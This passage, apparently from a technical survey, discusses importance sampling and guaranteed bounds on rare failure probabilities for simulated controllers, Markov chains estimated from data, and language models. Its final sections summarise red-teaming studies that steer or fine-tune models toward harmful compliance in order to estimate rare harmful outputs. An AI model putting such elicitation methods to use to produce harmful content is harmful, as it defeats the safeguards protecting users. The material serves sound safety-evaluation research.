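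If sampling shows with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of such a region is safe, the remaining 0.1% may all be failures, so the user has to add its probability to the upper bound on $p$. A method that proves the whole region safe except with a small error probability is more useful, because the user can subtract that error probability from $\delta$. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims for the second kind of guarantee by using sampling to tighten the limits inside the verifier.

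Verifying a controller over a whole run is harder than verifying one pass through its network, because errors in the computed bounds accumulate at each step. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this analysis works only for small controllers with hundreds of neurons. The paper works around this size limit by having a small, verified controller track the paths that a large learned planner proposes, which allows it to certify a whole range of starting states. A sampler could skip the certified starting states and run only from the others.

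## Agents whose environment is estimated or too complex to model

For a learned agent, the likelihood ratio of a run is often easy to compute, even if nobody understands how the agent works. It is much harder to prove a bound on that ratio over all failing runs. If the user has estimated the environment's probabilities from data, the ratio is also uncertain.

### A policy network in a simulator

Consider a neural network that steers a car or an aircraft in a simulator. At each step, the simulator draws a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, from a known density $d(x\mid s_t)$ that may depend on the state. The network observes the situation and chooses an action, possibly at random, and the simulator computes the next state. Suppose the user draws the disturbances from another density $q(x\mid s_t)$ and changes nothing else. The probabilities of a run under $P$ and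 $Q$ then contain the same factors for the sensors, the network and the physics, and these cancel:

$$L=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The ratio is exact, and the user doesn't have to look inside the network or the simulator to compute it. (In off-policy evaluation, it is the environment that cancels and the two policies that remain.)

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses a normal distribution as $q$, with two small neural networks setting its mean and covariance in each state. It trains these networks to approximate a smoothed version of the distribution of failing runs. On a pendulum that must stay upright, the trained proposal pushed in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. The table gives the average error relative to $p$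 over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Steps | $p$ | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | $1.96\times10^{-5}$ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | $5.90\times10^{-5}$ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | $2.23\times10^{-5}$ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | $6.59\times10^{-5}$ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

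The reference values of $p$ come from ten million crude runs. For the pendulum, about 196 of these runs fail, which gives a standard error of 7%, so the 6% in the table is within the uncertainty of the reference.

Delecki and colleagues report these errors but no confidence interval, and the spread between trials can't replace one. In the cross-entropy results for the pendulum, the estimates were about 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, because the learned proposal pushed the pendulum over on only one side.

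The published estimate averages runs from every stage of training, which aren't independent because each stage's proposal depends on earlier runs. To get a guaranteed interval, a user would first have to freeze the trained proposal and draw a fresh batch. Capped weights would then give a lower bound on $p$, but a small upper bound requires a bound on the weights, which the trained proposal doesn't provide.

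If the disturbances are normal, the likelihood ratio is unbounded wherever the network makes the proposal narrower than the original distribution. The user could force the proposal to be wider, but the bounds for single disturbances multiply over a run. If the proposal has the same mean and a 10% larger standard deviation, each disturbance contributes a factor of at most 1.1. An F-16 run has 1,200 disturbances, six at each of 200 steps, so the bound on its weight is $1.1^{1200}$, or about $5\times10^{49}$. A bound below 1 requires information about which disturbances cause failures, such as a neural certificate or a proof that the failure set is monotone.

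### Transition probabilities estimated from data

Sometimes the user has no simulator with known probabilities, only records of how the system behaved. The user then usually estimates each transition probability by counting and simulates the resulting chain. The likelihood ratio for the real system is uncertain because its numerator contains the true transition probabilities. If the true probability of every step on a path is 1% above its estimate, a path of 500 steps is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, times as probable as the user thinks.

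That is the worst case. If the 500 errors were independent and varied in sign, they would typically change the path's probability by about 25%. But a path that keeps returning to the same few states repeats the same errors. Crude simulation of the learned chain has this problem too, since it estimates the learned chain's failure probability, not the real system's, but importance sampling can make the wrong answer look more precise.

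Jegourel, Wang and Sun (2019), in *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, give a small example. From its start, a chain moves to a warning state with probability $a$ and otherwise ends safely. From the warning state, it fails with probability $c$ and otherwise returns to the start, so

$$p=\frac{ac}{1-a(1-c)}.$$

With $a=0.0001$ and $c=0.05$, the true $p$ is $5.0\times10^{-6}$. Suppose the user estimates $a$ as 0.0003 and $c$ as 0.0498. Under the zero-variance proposal for the estimated chain, every run has weight $1.49\times10^{-5}$. The normal-approximation interval therefore has width zero and contains only this value, which is about three times the true $p$.

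Their remedy starts from an interval Markov chain, which specifies a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The true chain is a fixed but unknown chain within these limits. The user samples once, from a proposal chosen for the estimated chain, and records how many times $n_j(s,s')$ each failing run $j$ made each transition. These counts turn the estimate into a function of the transition probabilities $A$:

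$$\hat p(A)=\frac1N\sum_{j:\,\omega_j\in F}\ \prod_{s,s'}\left(\frac{A(s,s')}{Q(s,s')}\right)^{n_j(s,s')}.$$

A random search then looks for the chains within the limits that minimize and maximize $\hat p(A)$. The probabilities out of each state must add up to 1, so the transitions can't all be set to their upper limits at once. The final interval extends from the smallest value minus the usual normal margin to the largest value plus the margin. The search accounts for errors in the data, and the margins account for sampling error.

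Jegourel and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times with 10,000 runs. The table shows the average 95% intervals and how often they contained the true $p$.

| System | True $p$ | Ordinary interval | Coverage | Interval-chain method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | $5.0\times10^{-6}$ | $1.494\times10^{-5}$, width zero | 0% | $2.49\times10^{-6}$ to $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | 100% |
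| Repair model, 125 states | $1.179\times10^{-7}$ | $1.104\times10^{-7}$ to $1.171\times10^{-7}$ | 27% | $1.029\times10^{-7}$ to $1.216\times10^{-7}$ | 75% |

In the repair model, the only unknown was a failure rate, which the user estimated as 0.0995 when the true value was 0.1. This error of half a percent changed $p$ by 5%. In the small example, the upper end of the new interval is 11 times the lower end. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about $a$, so more simulation can't narrow it much.

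Another test of the method used a 70-state chain, learned from the logs of a water-treatment testbed, to estimate the probability that a water level passes a threshold within 30 steps. Some of the ordinary 99% intervals from separate batches didn't overlap. The new intervals were about three times as wide and more consistent, but the true value is unknown.

The paper proposing the method acknowledges that it does not guarantee coverage, and the 75% coverage in the repair model confirms this. The margins rely on the normal approximation, which was already inaccurate in that model, where the ordinary interval contained the estimated chain's own failure probability only 80% of the time. The random search can also only find chains inside the limits, so the range it reports is too narrow unless it reaches the most extreme ones. In a repair model with 40,820 states, the user allowed failure rates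 from 0.00082 to 0.00118, but the intervals contained the true $p$ only for rates between 0.00088 and 0.00112.

### A bound for every chain the data allow

With the superharmonic condition, a user can turn limits on the transition probabilities into a guaranteed upper bound. Let $A^+(s,s')$ be the upper limit for each transition, and suppose the user finds a function $h$ that is 1 at the failure state, 0 at the safe state, and satisfies

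$$\sum_{s'}A^+(s,s')\,h(s')\ \le\ h(s)$$

everywhere else. The proposal moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $A^+(s,s')\,h(s')/h(s)$ and sends the remainder to the safe state. For any chain $A$ within the limits, a failing run has the weight

$$L(\omega)=h(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A(\omega_{i-1},\omega_i)}{A^+(\omega_{i-1},\omega_i)}\ \le\ h(s_0).$$

The user can't compute this weight because $A$ is unknown, but doesn't need to. Multiplying the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for the share of failing runs by $h(s_0)$ gives a valid upper bound on $p$. The total error probability is at most the error probability for the limits on the transitions plus the error probability for the sampling.

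How much the upper limits raise $h$ depends on the length of the runs. For the earlier walk from 0 to 10, with the constant-0.3 walk as the reduced chain, $h(1)$ was 0.000279. If every upper limit is 1% above the corresponding probability, at 0.303 for going up and 0.707 for going down, $h(1)$ rises to 0.000337. With limits 10% above, it rises to 0.0029, more than ten times the original value. This walk usually ends after a few steps, but the effect is greater in a chain that stays in the same state with an estimated probability of 0.995. An upper limit 1% above that estimate reaches 1, and the condition then has no solution unless failure from that state is impossible.

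The estimates also have the largest relative error for rare transitions, which matter most. With 10,000 observations of a state and an error probability of $10^{-5}$, Hoeffding's inequality places each transition probability within 0.025 of its estimate. For a transition with a true probability of 0.0001, that margin is 250 times the true value. If the transition occurred once in the data, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at the same confidence is about 0.0015, still 15 times the true value.

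Transitions that never occurred in the data are a further difficulty. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions are possible, or at least a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Without such knowledge, no finite record can rule out a very rare unseen transition, so no guarantee about eventual failure is possible. The user must also be able to return the system to its start as often as needed. Their method computes bounds on the transition probabilities from the samples, without importance sampling, and then solves for the worst and best cases numerically, so the state space can't be too large.

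### The simulator and the world

An interval from simulation covers the failure probability in the simulator. The user can draw conclusions from it about the system in operation only by also bounding how much that system differs from the simulator. The aircraft experiment by Delecki and colleagues assumes a single intruding aircraft that the collision-avoidance system perceives perfectly. Its $p$ of $2.23\times10^{-5}$ therefore leaves out every collision caused by a missed detection.

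The same gap can arise unnoticed when the user chooses $P$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* requires a formula for the density of the starting conditions. It suggests approximating a complicated distribution with a standard one if necessary, but the guarantee then applies to the standard distribution rather than the original.

In principle, a likelihood ratio can bridge the gap. Suppose the simulator is correct except for the disturbances, and the real density of a step's disturbances is never more than $\kappa$ times the density in the simulator. Then

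$$p_{\text{world}}\ \le\ \kappa^{T}\,p_{\text{simulator}}$$

for runs of $T$ steps. With $\kappa=1.01$ and the 200 steps of the F-16 experiment, the factor is 7.3, which might be acceptable.

But the limit also has to hold for the extreme disturbances that cause rare failures. If the real disturbances are normal with a standard deviation 1% larger than in the simulator, a disturbance of five standard deviations is 27% more likely than in the simulator, and the ratio grows without bound for larger disturbances. Estimating $\kappa$ from field data would require many observations of such extremes. Engineers can stage some of them on a test track, but nobody can make them more common in ordinary operation.

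### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can compute the exact likelihood ratio of a whole answer under two models by multiplying the ratios for its tokens. This requires no model of the environment if the failure depends only on the text, but it is unclear whether anyone can bound the ratio.

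The early work randomized the input instead. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models with one, two and four layers that always choose the most probable next token. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model output a given token. The true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, while each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Two importance-sampling methods, which changed the input distribution to favour the target token, did better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolate it.

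All the methods returned point estimates, and estimates of zero were common. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, and fitting the curve required the true probabilities. A guaranteed bound from the same budget would have been far too loose, because 65,536 crude runs without the target token show only that $p$ is below $4.6\times10^{-5}$.

On the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu applied importance splitting to the model's activations, which avoids many of these zeros. However, the activations come from a fitted distribution, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the fit. They traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

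Later work mostly fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random answer is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, although only 1.6% of its most probable answers were harmful. Their proposal distribution was the same model with a vector added to its activations to make it more likely to comply. Importance sampling with this proposal matched the crude estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for probabilities down to about $10^{-4}$.

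The method is judged by how close its estimates are to those from crude sampling, which can't check the smallest values. For one question to the model Phi-4, the method's estimate was $5.0\times10^{-12}$, while for a reworded version it was 0.0015. The first estimate may be right, or the proposal may have missed the most likely harmful answers. Ten thousand crude samples without a harmful answer would show only that $p$ is below 0.0003.

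Angell and colleagues can limit the weights by mixing the proposal with the original model at every token. If each has a share of one half, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, but the limit over 100 tokens is still about $10^{30}$. They can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the weight stops changing. With ten mixed tokens, the weight is at most 1,024, which is still useless as an upper bound on a probability.

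*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the rarest events so far that have a reliable reference value. The method trains a copy of the model until it produces the event often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. In one family of events, for probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

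That factor describes events whose probabilities were already known. It isn't a confidence interval for a new event, and the variance formula in the paper explains why the samples can't provide one:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-Q(F)}{Q(F)}+\frac{\chi^2}{Q(F)}\right].$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their mean. The user can estimate $Q(F)$ by counting failures, but the estimate of $\chi^2$ is too small when a batch misses the failures with the largest weights, as the sample variance was in the two-region example. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise a different distance measure that is easier to estimate, and they state that one can't certify coverage of unobserved failures from the observed weights.

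Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explores unusual texts by making repeated small changes to them. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, it never produced them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model but shifts effort towards promising partial answers, much as importance splitting does. Neither approach provides the missing weight bound.

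### Why the coupling method doesn't carry over to text

The coupling method needs a function $h$ of the state, and for a language model the state is the entire text so far. The ideal $h$ is the probability that the finished text will be a failure. As Yang and colleagues point out, computing it means summing over all continuations, and GPT-2 can produce about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts. For any other $h$, the one-step expectation is a sum over the vocabulary, which is about 50,000 terms for GPT-2. But the inequality has to hold for every text the model could write.

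A suitable $h$ is easy to write down when failure simply means that a particular token appears. Suppose someone has proved that the model never gives this token a probability above $\varepsilon$, whatever the text before it. With $v$ tokens still to come, $h=1-(1-\varepsilon)^v$ satisfies the one-step condition. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-9}$ and the answer has 100 tokens, every failing run has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. For harmful advice or a destructive sequence of commands, no single token decides the outcome, and nobody has found a reduced chain or an ordering of texts by danger. An extra sentence can make a text more dangerous or turn it into a refusal.

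Failure is also less clear-cut than a collision. Angell and colleagues use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, so even a valid interval would cover only the probability that this model classifies it as harmful.

When an agent uses tools or talks to people, the probabilities of their replies cancel in the likelihood ratio, provided they respond in the same way to the same messages from the agent and the proposal. Angell and colleagues give the estimator for conversations with a simulated user. A live environment is a poor place to run the proposal, because the proposal is a version of the agent chosen for failing often. Files, accounts and memory also have to be restored before each run. In practice, the runs therefore take place in a sandbox, and the interval covers failures in that sandbox.

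The table compares what the guaranteed methods require with what each kind of agent can provide. Methods that use a known weight bound don't need the one-step expectation or the ordering, though proofs of such a bound usually rely on them.

| Demand | Policy network in a simulator | Environment estimated from data | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | Yes, if the disturbance densities are known | No, only a range | Yes, with access to the token probabilities |
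| Weight bound below 1 | With a certificate or a known failure region | Only if it holds for every chain within the limits | None known for realistic failures |
| One-step expectation | An integral that a verifier can bound for small systems | A range that widens with the uncertainty | An exact sum at each visited text, but no useful $h$ |
| State ordering | For some simple dynamics | For some models, such as queues | None known |
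| Independent resets | Yes | Yes in the learned chain, often not in the real system | Yes for text alone, only in a sandbox with tools |
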